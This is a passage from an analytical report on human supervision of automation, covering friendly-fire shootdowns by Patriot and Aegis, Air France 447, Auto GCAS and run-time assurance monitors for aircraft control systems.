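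BEA limited the bias by studying other crews who had faced the same fault, on 13 earlier flights where Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable speed readings while cruising. None of those crews carried out the official procedure, and four did not correctly identify the problem. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights. In a separate review of crews' reports, many crews had found the warning inconsistent with what they thought was happening. Doubting the warning and missing the procedure were therefore normal behaviour, and a regulator could expect them from other crews.

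On the 13 flights in the comparison, altitude generally stayed within about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents, while Air France 447 climbed about 3,000 feet and stalled. Its crew's sustained pull on the controls was unusual, although BEA found one other flight, in 2003, on which both pilots had pulled up sharply and then recovered. Allowing for hindsight means asking what other competent people did with the same information, not assuming that every action was reasonable.

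The McCain reports had no such comparison group, and descriptions of the cause vary. The Maritime Executive's article on the Navy's investigation attributed the collision largely to "a simple human error", followed by a loss of situational awareness. According to Professional Mariner, the safety board put the Navy's poor oversight first and listed the bridge team's loss of awareness as a contributing factor. The facts are much the same in both accounts. A finding of "loss of awareness" gives a designer little to work on, as Dekker argued about such reports in general, but an engineer can change a mode that lets one person transfer the steering.

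### The failures that operators caught

Investigators mostly study failures that ended badly, so even accurate reports give a distorted picture of how reliable operators are. Suppose a type of equipment fails 1,000 times. Operators handle 990 of the failures and mishandle ten, and all ten end in accidents. Investigators then find operator error in every accident, although operators succeeded 99 percent of the time. If operators had mishandled 500 of the failures, there would be more reports, but investigators would still find operator error in each one. Judging how well operators work as a safeguard therefore requires also counting the failures that caused no accident.

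BEA's two reviews cover 28 different incidents of lost airspeed besides Air France 447. These counts can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because investigators know about only some of the incidents, and BEA complains that crews often report them too vaguely to be useful. Still, crews usually survived this failure, which is not apparent from the crash alone.

Successful outcomes can also hide a safeguard that is not working. Before 2009 the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities knew that probes sometimes iced up, but they considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no known flight had strayed far from its path. On the flights that BEA examined, however, nobody had followed the procedure. The crews got through because the fault was short and they mostly kept the aircraft steady.

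Even the count of failures caused by cyberattacks is unreliable. The smaller Polish plant reported its shutdown "for informational purposes only", and CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. The attackers had destroyed most of the evidence. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* explains that investigators could reconstruct the attackers' route only because one router ran old software that kept its logs through a factory reset. Without the other attacks that day, the shutdown would probably have been recorded as a contractor's mistake that staff had fixed.

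Some failures that operators appear to have handled well may therefore be attacks that nobody recognised. Investigations of combat shootdowns similarly miss the cases where a crew correctly held its fire, because there is no wreckage to examine. CERT Polska advises reporting unexplained failures and disruptions as well as confirmed attacks. The Record contrasts this with the European Union's cybersecurity rules, which require companies to report much less.

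## Investigations of aircraft shot down by their own side

An air-defence crew may have a minute or less to decide whether an approaching object is an enemy missile or a returning friendly aircraft. The crew usually cannot see the object. Radar tracks it, a computer classifies the track from its flight path and other characteristics, and the operator sees the result as an icon on a screen, as MIT Technology Review described for the US Army's Patriot system.

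IFF and data links help the crew recognise friendly aircraft. A friendly aircraft automatically replies to an IFF query with a code, which may be encrypted. Friendly aircraft on a data link such as Link 16 transmit their own positions and identities without being queried.

A correct encrypted IFF reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A ship may get no reply because the contact is an enemy missile, because a friendly aircraft's IFF equipment is broken, or because a fault in the ship's own computers lost the reply, and all three may look the same on the screen. In peacetime a crew can wait to find out which it is. Kevin Eyer, who commanded three US Navy cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that ships under attack must shoot down anything they cannot positively identify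 as friendly. An undetected IFF fault can then make a friendly aircraft a target.

### A Tornado classified as a missile

A Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at 2:48 am local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was descending through about 18,000 feet towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry.

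The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, appeared and seemed to be coming straight at them. They interrogated the track by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and the crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed. According to the inquiry, they had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track, which was actually a friendly Tornado, as its path changed.

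Several safeguards had failed by then, for different reasons. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land matched them. The Tornado's IFF had worked when ground crew tested it before engine start, but it had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The crew could use the procedure for aircraft without IFF only if they knew that theirs had failed.

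The Patriot battery could also have checked for a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had no data link of its own and contacted its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

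Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the losses for the US Army, gives the crew much less time to decide, under ten seconds, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for matching equipment to the soldiers who use it.) The two figures may measure different things, since a track can be on the screen for some time before the crew has to act on it. Ten seconds would have been too short to ask the neighbouring battery about the track, which a crew with a minute might have been able to do.

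The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended two changes that would not depend on a Patriot crew's awareness. Aircrews would check their IFF with a controller after every take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit would show a warning for every kind of IFF failure. With either change, the Tornado's crew could have learned, well before they came within range of the battery, that they needed to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF.

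### "Bring your launchers to ready"

Patriot has two main operating modes: semi-automatic, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the launch, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an early system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there in a nuclear war would have been hostile. Patriot works in lower, busier airspace, where many of the objects it tracks are friendly aircraft.

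When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to engage Iraqi Scud missiles too quickly for a person to take part in every step. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses, and the Army came to rely on automatic mode. Hawley's main objection is that the mode is nearly all or nothing and gives operators few chances to influence what the system does.

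After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

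The second loss happened under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered the subordinate batteries to "bring your launchers to ready". The director meant only for them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

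There was no ballistic missile. The interceptor that Patriot launched carries its own seeker, which switches on near the expected target. The seeker searched the area and found a US Navy F-18, and the interceptor steered into it, killing the pilot.

The standby rule gave commanders their second look, but it also meant that an order to make the launchers ready removed the last barrier to firing if the batteries were in automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have been a harmless precaution. The director either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. As on the John S. McCain, a single fact already available in the equipment, in this case the mode, would probably have been enough to prevent the accident.

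An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement. An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and the board thought there was enough evidence after the launch to justify doing so. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the board's reasoning was an obvious case of hindsight bias. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and Hawley never believed they knew for certain that they had engaged an F-18. As far as they could tell, they were shooting at a ballistic missile. To abort in time, the director would have had to realise that the track was false while the missile was still in flight, after years of hearing that the system could be trusted.

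### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The general worried that operators trusted the automation completely and did not take in what their screens showed.

Hawley's team traced these failings to decisions made years earlier. Designers had left operators the tasks they could not automate, as Bainbridge had warned, and nobody had worked out what those tasks were or tested whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and no warning about it reached the training courses. The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

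Staffing and training made this worse. The Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and its own inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills". According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

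Hawley's chain of causes deserves more weight than most, because such chains are easy to construct after an accident and he had set out much of his beforehand, in an unpublished 1992 paper warning against reliance on the automatic mode. A technical specialist on the Army's inquiry later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. But an accurate warning does not show how much each cause contributed, and Hawley had been arguing for this view for over a decade.

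The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion about the automation. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

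At that ratio, even a very low error rate produces a large share of mistaken shots. Patriot fired at only about one in 20,000 friendly flights, but two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were errors. If Iraq had launched 900 missiles and the error rate had stayed the same, two of 902 engagements, or 0.2 percent, would have been errors. The Board thought that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

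The Board recommended giving operators more control and fixing the encrypted IFF, which had also performed badly in many exercises. It also recommended improving the links between air-defence units, and described a Patriot battery as "very much alone" on the battlefield. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that it had mistaken for an enemy one.

After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck.

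In 2007 Hawley recommended better training and a redesign that would make operators effective supervisors. Ten years later he was more pessimistic, writing that he no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. He argued that people are very poor at staying vigilant and at maintaining the broad situational awareness they need to decide whether to intervene, so it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to supervise such a system reliably. He did not conclude that automation should be removed, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who insisted on approving every step.

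### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. It fired at two of the Truman's own F/A-18 Super Hornets as they were returning to the carrier. The Navy released its investigation a year later with many passages blacked out. The times below, in Greenwich Mean Time, come from Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

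| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5:00 pm | The carrier group launches strikes on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen |
| About 6:00 to 9:00 pm | The Link 16 data link is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders switch some strike jets to air defence |
| 11:25 to 11:26 pm | Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two returning jets |
| The next five minutes | Reports of friendly fire spread, but the officer on watch for the carrier group gives no order to stop |

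The crew of the first jet saw the missile launch and assumed it was meant for a drone. When the missile turned towards them, they ejected, and both survived. The crew of the second jet accelerated away, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

According to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the carrier group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones that night. The crew directing the fight from Gettysburg's combat information centre mistook the returning jets for more cruise missiles.

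Almost every source of information the crew could have used to catch their mistake was partly unavailable or unreliable. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks. The ship's IFF had several intermittent faults. It sometimes displayed out-of-date information and sometimes failed to show encrypted replies or match them with other data. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar on the aircraft that normally watches over the group was also faulty.

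An intermittent fault can mislead a crew more than a complete breakdown, because each time the equipment works normally, the crew has reason to think it is sound. As the jets were returning, a new watch took over in the combat information centre. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, nobody on that watch knew that the IFF was failing, and they believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Anything still flying towards the carrier without an IFF reply would therefore have looked hostile.

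That mistaken belief arose partly because the ship had worked so little with the rest of the group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had earlier cut a joint exercise from ten days to two. Gettysburg did not help plan the night's strikes, and members of its watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

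### What the captain could have known

Investigators placed most of the blame on Gettysburg's captain. They found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team in the combat information centre could not help restore it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* quotes their findings that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available. The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. Crew members had also skipped procedures, and calls to cease fire were either not heard or ignored.

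In Billings's terms, faulty IFF and data links lowered the level of awareness the captain could attain. The Navy claims that the captain fell short even of that lower level, which could be true even though the equipment was faulty. Better training might have helped the captain use the information that remained, but only working equipment, or at least a clear indication that it was not working, could have made up for the missing information.

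Investigators also held the captain responsible because he could have understood and reduced the problems with the ship's equipment and the crew's proficiency. This is a stronger argument than the finding of low awareness, because it concerns days of preparation rather than a few seconds of confusion. A captain has time during a deployment to ask whether the IFF works and to make sure each new watch knows the answer. But the investigators also wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had constrained the decision to fire, and that action at several levels could have prevented it.

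Eyer, the retired cruiser captain, published a defence of the crew in early 2025, before the Navy released its findings. He accepts that a captain bears ultimate responsibility and that the crew might have avoided the shot by following its own procedures. But he complains that the Navy tends to blame one captain because this discourages awkward questions about everyone else.

Relying on unnamed sources, Eyer wrote that different members of the crew had evidence that the jet was friendly. One operator received a correct IFF reply from it before the radar coverage was reduced, but the crew labelled it a missile when the radar picked it up again. A second operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the computer. On the carrier, someone announced over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough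 to be heard through the noise.

According to Eyer, the ship's software was delaying IFF replies, the position reports that aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from the electronic warfare operators. He says the Navy delivered the software with these faults and never told the ship. The official findings later supported part of his account, listing problems with the IFF and the Link 16 position reports. A Navy officer also told reporters that the IFF software fault affected other ships. The allegation that the Navy knew about the faults and kept them from the crew remains unconfirmed.

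Eyer also mentions an automatic safeguard that can fail silently. Before any launch, the ship's weapon system sends an IFF query and will not fire if the target gives a correct encrypted reply. If the reply is lost inside the ship, the safeguard no longer prevents the launch and gives no sign that it has failed. Engineers cannot fix this by forbidding launches without a reply, because enemy missiles never reply. They need a separate check that the IFF is working, such as regularly querying an aircraft already known to be friendly.

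The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, but this is hard to reconcile with the faults listed in the same article. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that Gettysburg and many other warships use, and has started 15 training initiatives. It would have had little reason to do either if the captain's judgement had been the only problem. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention the IFF or Link 16.

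Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted a share of the responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the carrier group and that an accurate assessment would have led to more questions and better support. A fleet commander is well placed to notice that a ship has faulty IFF, an unreliable data link and little practice with its group, because these facts accumulate over weeks, whereas the captain had to put them together during an attack.

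The carrier group's supervision also failed. Eyer explains that the group's commander uses "command by negation", under which subordinates such as Gettysburg's captain act on their own authority unless the commander overrules them. Silence therefore counts as consent, much as it does in Patriot's automatic mode. The officer on watch for the commander did not overrule anything for almost five minutes, and by then both missiles had reached the end of their flight. People who supervise other people this way need time and information just as much as people who supervise machines.

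Punishing a commander and explaining a shootdown serve different purposes. A navy may reasonably hold captains responsible for everything their ships do, because that gives them a strong reason to find out what is broken. But the finding of "low situational awareness", like the similar one about the John S. McCain, is of little use to an engineer. Knowing that the IFF was failing and that friendly jets were still in the air would probably have prevented the shots, and people or equipment in the carrier group had both pieces of information.

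### Losses in 2026

*Why Modern Militaries Still Struggle with Friendly Fire* (Abraham, 2026) reports that American forces have lost at least four more fighters to apparent friendly fire in the war with Iran. Three F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, attributed the losses to apparent friendly fire by Kuwaiti air defences. All six crew members ejected safely.

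On 4 December an F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected and was rescued. Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) reports Central Command's preliminary finding that another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake. The full investigation is not yet public. The Pentagon has announced that it will replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

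These losses show that the problem persists, but the published facts are not enough to determine the causes. They do not establish whether IFF or data links failed, what the crews saw on their displays, or how much of the work was automated. The F-16 case may have little to do with supervising automation, since a pilot who picks out a target and fires is doing the task directly.

### Patriot and Aegis compared

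Patriot and Aegis do similar jobs with different equipment and crews, so comparing them gives some idea of what design, training and organisation each contribute.

| | Patriot, 2003 | Aegis on Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People at the controls | Two in a van, linked to a battalion headquarters | A captain and a full watch team |
| Who or what launched | The crew at the Tornado; the system at the F-18 | The captain decided to fire |
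| Mistaken identity | Anti-radiation missile; ballistic missile | Anti-ship cruise missiles |
| IFF | Tornado's equipment faulty, one set of codes not loaded | Ship's equipment faulty, watch unaware |
| Contact with other units | Tornado battery relied on a radio relay | Link 16 unreliable, little time with the group |
| Training | Short, with an emphasis on drills | Joint exercise cut from ten days to two |

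Patriot's design is the best explanation for the F-18 shootdown. If the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, an order to prepare could not have launched a missile. But a person decided to fire at the Tornado and at both Super Hornets. Requiring human approval would not have protected these three aircraft, because the people who approved firing relied on the same wrong classification that an automatic system would have used.

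Having a larger team was not enough to prevent a shootdown either. After 2003, Army officials concluded that two people in a van could no longer run Patriot engagements, and in 2006 they tested a new command centre for Patriot battalions, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. Gettysburg already had a combat information centre of this kind. If Eyer's account is right, its team collected more information than two people could have, but the decisive information never reached the captain. Hawley also lists the 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes, another Aegis cruiser, among the incidents that should have alerted Patriot's developers.

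The 2006 test did not show what the larger centre added, because the soldiers taking part had completed the scheduled training events without reaching the performance goals. Mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft remained all too frequent in the test, as did the lost tracks and broken connections that lead to them. Poor training may have hidden a real benefit from the new centre, or the centre may have helped little.

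Training was weak in both services. Patriot crews had practised routines and rarely faced confusing cases in which the computer was wrong. The Army has since added such cases and taught crews to question the computer's classification, but Hawley reported in 2017 that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script. Gettysburg's crew had completed its required training but had hardly practised with the aircraft it was protecting. More drills on the ship alone would not have taught the crew how those aircraft were to return.

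The clearest similarity is organisational, because in both cases the people who planned the aircraft's return to base had not coordinated it with the people who might shoot at them. The Tornado followed its published route and height, but whoever wrote the procedure had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries. In the Super Hornets' case, Gettysburg's watch did not understand the return plan at all.

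Two systems and four aircraft are too few to measure how much each factor matters. The inquiries also leave out the correct decisions that Aegis crews must have made as the Houthis tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times between October 2023 and the shootdown. The comparison can still rule out simple remedies, because the Navy fired on its own aircraft even with a person deciding on each shot and a full team advising that person.

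The Defense Science Board's proposal for safe return corridors addresses the shared problem more directly. Friendly aircraft would fly home along an agreed path, and a crew would check whether a track was inside it before firing. The crew would need to know only that one fact, rather than broadly understand the airspace, and could check it even with a broken IFF. The proposal would depend on every unit having the current plan, which Gettysburg's watch did not have, and on the enemy not learning the path and sending a missile along it.

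## Building automation that stays safe without an alert operator

With safe return corridors, an air-defence crew would need to know less, but someone would still have to check each track against the corridors. If a danger develops within seconds, engineers can have the machine handle it without an operator. Johnson and colleagues list four kinds of safety measure for AI that advises on firing weapons: inherently safe designs, safety reserves, mechanisms for failing safely, and procedural safeguards during operations. Engineers can settle most of the first three when they design the system, but procedural safeguards depend on what the crew does at the time.

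### A fallback state the machine can reach alone

A fallback state is useful only if the system can still reach it after a failure and stay in it until help arrives. The Polish wind farms met both conditions because they kept generating safely without instructions. A driverless taxi that stops at a junction also meets them, but so many Waymo cars stopped during the San Francisco power cut that some held up emergency crews. Designers therefore also have to consider what happens if every machine falls back at once.

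Stopping is dangerous for some machines. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, notes that a drone can hover or fly home and a wheeled robot can stop where it is, but a walking robot has no equivalent while it is moving. It stays upright by adjusting its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, so an emergency stop on a staircase can make it fall. An experiment Sabouri cites found that robots hit the ground about three times as fast in an uncontrolled fall as in a controlled descent, and so with about nine times the energy. The right fallback depends on what the robot is doing, since it might crouch on flat ground but have to finish the step and brace itself if it is on stairs. Sabouri describes this kind of recovery during a cyberattack as a largely unaddressed problem.

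The nearest thing an aircraft has to a safe condition is steady flight, which lasts only until the fuel runs out. A warship under missile attack may have no safe condition, because holding fire exposes the ship and firing endangers friendly aircraft. In that case, the designer can only choose the less dangerous default for each level of threat.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-documented fallback of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014. It is meant to keep pilots who have fainted in a hard turn, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

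Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the system works:

1. The aircraft's inertial navigation system places it on a stored map of the terrain.
2. The computer projects the aircraft's path, allowing for a hard recovery and for errors in the map and sensors.
3. It builds a profile of the ground nearby.
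4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If they touch, the autopilot rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control once the danger has passed.

Whether pilots would accept an automatic recovery depended largely on when it began. In test flights, pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The engineers concluded that an automatic recovery should begin no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull would still clear the ground.

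The combined errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted recovery have to fit within those 1.5 seconds, or 375 metres of flight at 250 metres a second. If the errors added up to two seconds, the designers would have to choose between starting the recovery early enough to annoy pilots and sometimes starting it too late.

The design of the Air Force's collision avoidance system follows three principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots can switch off a system that gets in their way, and then it protects nobody. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to earn the pilots' trust.

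The Air Force had tried warnings first. According to Niedober and colleagues, warning systems have greatly reduced this type of accident in aviation, but a Pentagon review in 2005 and 2006 found that they had not changed the rate in fighter and attack aircraft. A warning works only if the pilot is conscious, recognises it and responds correctly. The review concluded that fighters could meet a Pentagon target of halving accidents only with automatic recovery. Asked for the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with, 80 percent of the engineers and 65 percent of the test pilots closest to the project chose a computer that does the whole job and then tells the person what it did.

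### Aircraft saved and false activations

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Auto-GCAS saved two pilots within four months of entering service. The first was making a steep strafing attack when the system pulled the aircraft up, a split second before it would have hit the ground. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes the fourth confirmed save, in which the pilot had passed out.

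The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, credited it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by July 2020. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. In December 2026 the head of the company's Israeli branch gave those figures as a minimum while announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Unless the published count is out of date, the system has saved two aircraft in the past six years, compared with ten in its first six.

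Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The late trigger makes that judgement more reliable than usual, since a pilot who has not pulled up by then has at most about 1.5 seconds left. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes, but Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as a design aim based on past accidents. A measured success rate would also have to count equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway.

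False activations are harder to avoid in aircraft other than the F-16. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* examined a NASA version for civil aircraft, which prevented 98.5 percent of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated conditions. But when checked against records of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened needlessly on over 30 percent of them, especially around airports. The F-16 probably has an advantage because it can recover so sharply. An aircraft that can only pull up gently has to start earlier, when a normal approach to a runway may still be hard to distinguish from an impending crash.

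*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that operational F-16 pilots generally trusted the system in its first year and tended to blame its faults on hardware. The display shows two arrows that move toward each other as an automatic recovery approaches, and Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use them to take greater risks near the ground. If many did so, they would lose some of the safety the system provides.

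The Air Force Research Laboratory says Auto GCAS moved to the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two of its jets. The system's record is strong evidence that a machine can safely take over a narrow task when the pilot cannot act. It is weaker evidence about hacking and combat damage, because it comes from aircraft that were neither hacked nor damaged. A torn wing may not survive the pull-up, and a false position would make the system check the aircraft's path against the wrong terrain.

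### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Engineers can supervise software in the same way that Auto GCAS supervises a pilot. In this approach, called run-time assurance, a separate monitor checks the system while it runs and intervenes before the system breaks a safety limit.

The best-known form is the Simplex design, described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). A complex, unverified controller does the normal work while a verified backup controller continuously calculates a safe response. If a monitor, also verified, detects an imminent safety violation, a switch sends the backup's commands to the equipment instead.

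Engineers then only have to prove that the simpler parts work, which helps when the main controller is a neural network that nobody can fully check. The monitor can also work without identifying what has gone wrong. Snyder and Heitzenrater (2024) explain in *Enhancing Cybersecurity and Cyber Resiliency of Weapon Systems* that modern systems have too many combinations of failures to list, so newer methods define the states in which a system should remain. A monitor can enforce those states whether the controller has a programming error or an intruder has taken it over.

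The monitor has to act while the backup can still rescue the system. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, calculate this by repeatedly simulating the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state:

safety margin = the smaller of (the smallest margin along the simulated path) and (the margin at its end)

The first term checks that the aircraft never crosses a limit during the manoeuvre, and the second checks that it ends in a condition it can maintain, such as level flight. Suppose the limit is a minimum altitude of 1,000 feet and the aircraft is diving through 4,000. If the simulated recovery gets down to 1,200 feet before levelling off, the margin is 200 feet. In a steeper dive, the recovery might get down to 1,050 feet, leaving a margin of only 50 feet even though it starts from the same altitude.

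A Simplex switch changes abruptly from one controller to the other. Singletary and colleagues blend the two:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command

As the margin shrinks, *λ* rises from 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, to 1 at the limit, where the backup does. The team tested this on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, acceleration and the area the aircraft could enter. The pilot tried to break the limits, and the system kept the aircraft within them every time. Hostile commands from a pilot are a reasonable substitute for those of a hacked controller, but the tests did not cover damage or falsified sensors.

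*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a design that doesn't need a verified backup controller. The backup generates a sequence of commands that should leave the system permanently safe, and a checker tests the sequence before the system uses it. If a new sequence fails, the system can still follow the last one that passed. The researchers used this method to prevent collisions among simulated aircraft, even though both the main controller and the backup could be wrong.

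Engineers must instead prove that the checker correctly predicts how the aircraft will move. Combat damage can make those predictions wrong. The checker must then either learn how the damaged aircraft handles or allow much wider margins, which cause more false activations.

### Dropping functions in a planned order

Some systems have no single manoeuvre that makes them safe, but they can still shut down their least important functions first. For example, a ship could do this if damage reduced its power supply from 10 megawatts to 6.

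| Priority | Function | Power needed (MW) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pumps, firefighting and steering | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Defensive radar and weapons | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | Communications and navigation | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | Propulsion at low speed | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | Propulsion at full speed | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 6 | Kitchens, laundry and hot water | 1.0 | 10.0 |

The computer keeps the first four functions and cuts the last two within a fraction of a second. Without a ranking, the overload could shut down the generators and cut power to everything. This works without anyone understanding the damage, but the ranking has to suit the situation. In a narrow channel, propulsion may matter more than radar. Officers could choose in advance among a few rankings, such as one for harbour and one for battle, which is much easier than deciding what to cut after a hit.

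In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) are concerned about "brittle" automation, which compensates for a problem until it reaches a limit and then fails suddenly. In their example, an unmanned boat increases engine power to hold its position, but it may be unable to tell whether the cause is a strong current or seaweed around the propeller. Cowen and Williams want the boat to report that it is compensating and how quickly the problem is growing, much as Bainbridge recommended for process plants.

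Cowen and Williams also propose reducing automation as conditions worsen. This is riskier, because it gives people more work when they may already be overloaded. The boat could instead slow down or abandon part of its mission. Cowen and Williams report no test of their proposal, and graceful degradation in general has no record comparable to that of Auto GCAS. The argument for it rests mainly on reasoning and individual cases.

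### Why a second channel may add little protection

Monitors and fallbacks often depend on a spare channel, such as a second computer or set of cables. Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 uses, and either can do the job alone. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million uses.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels. Shared causes then produce double failures with probability 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million uses. Independent failures coincide with probability (0.95 × 0.001)², which adds about one more, for a total of about 51.

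| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail, per million uses |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 20% | 201 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

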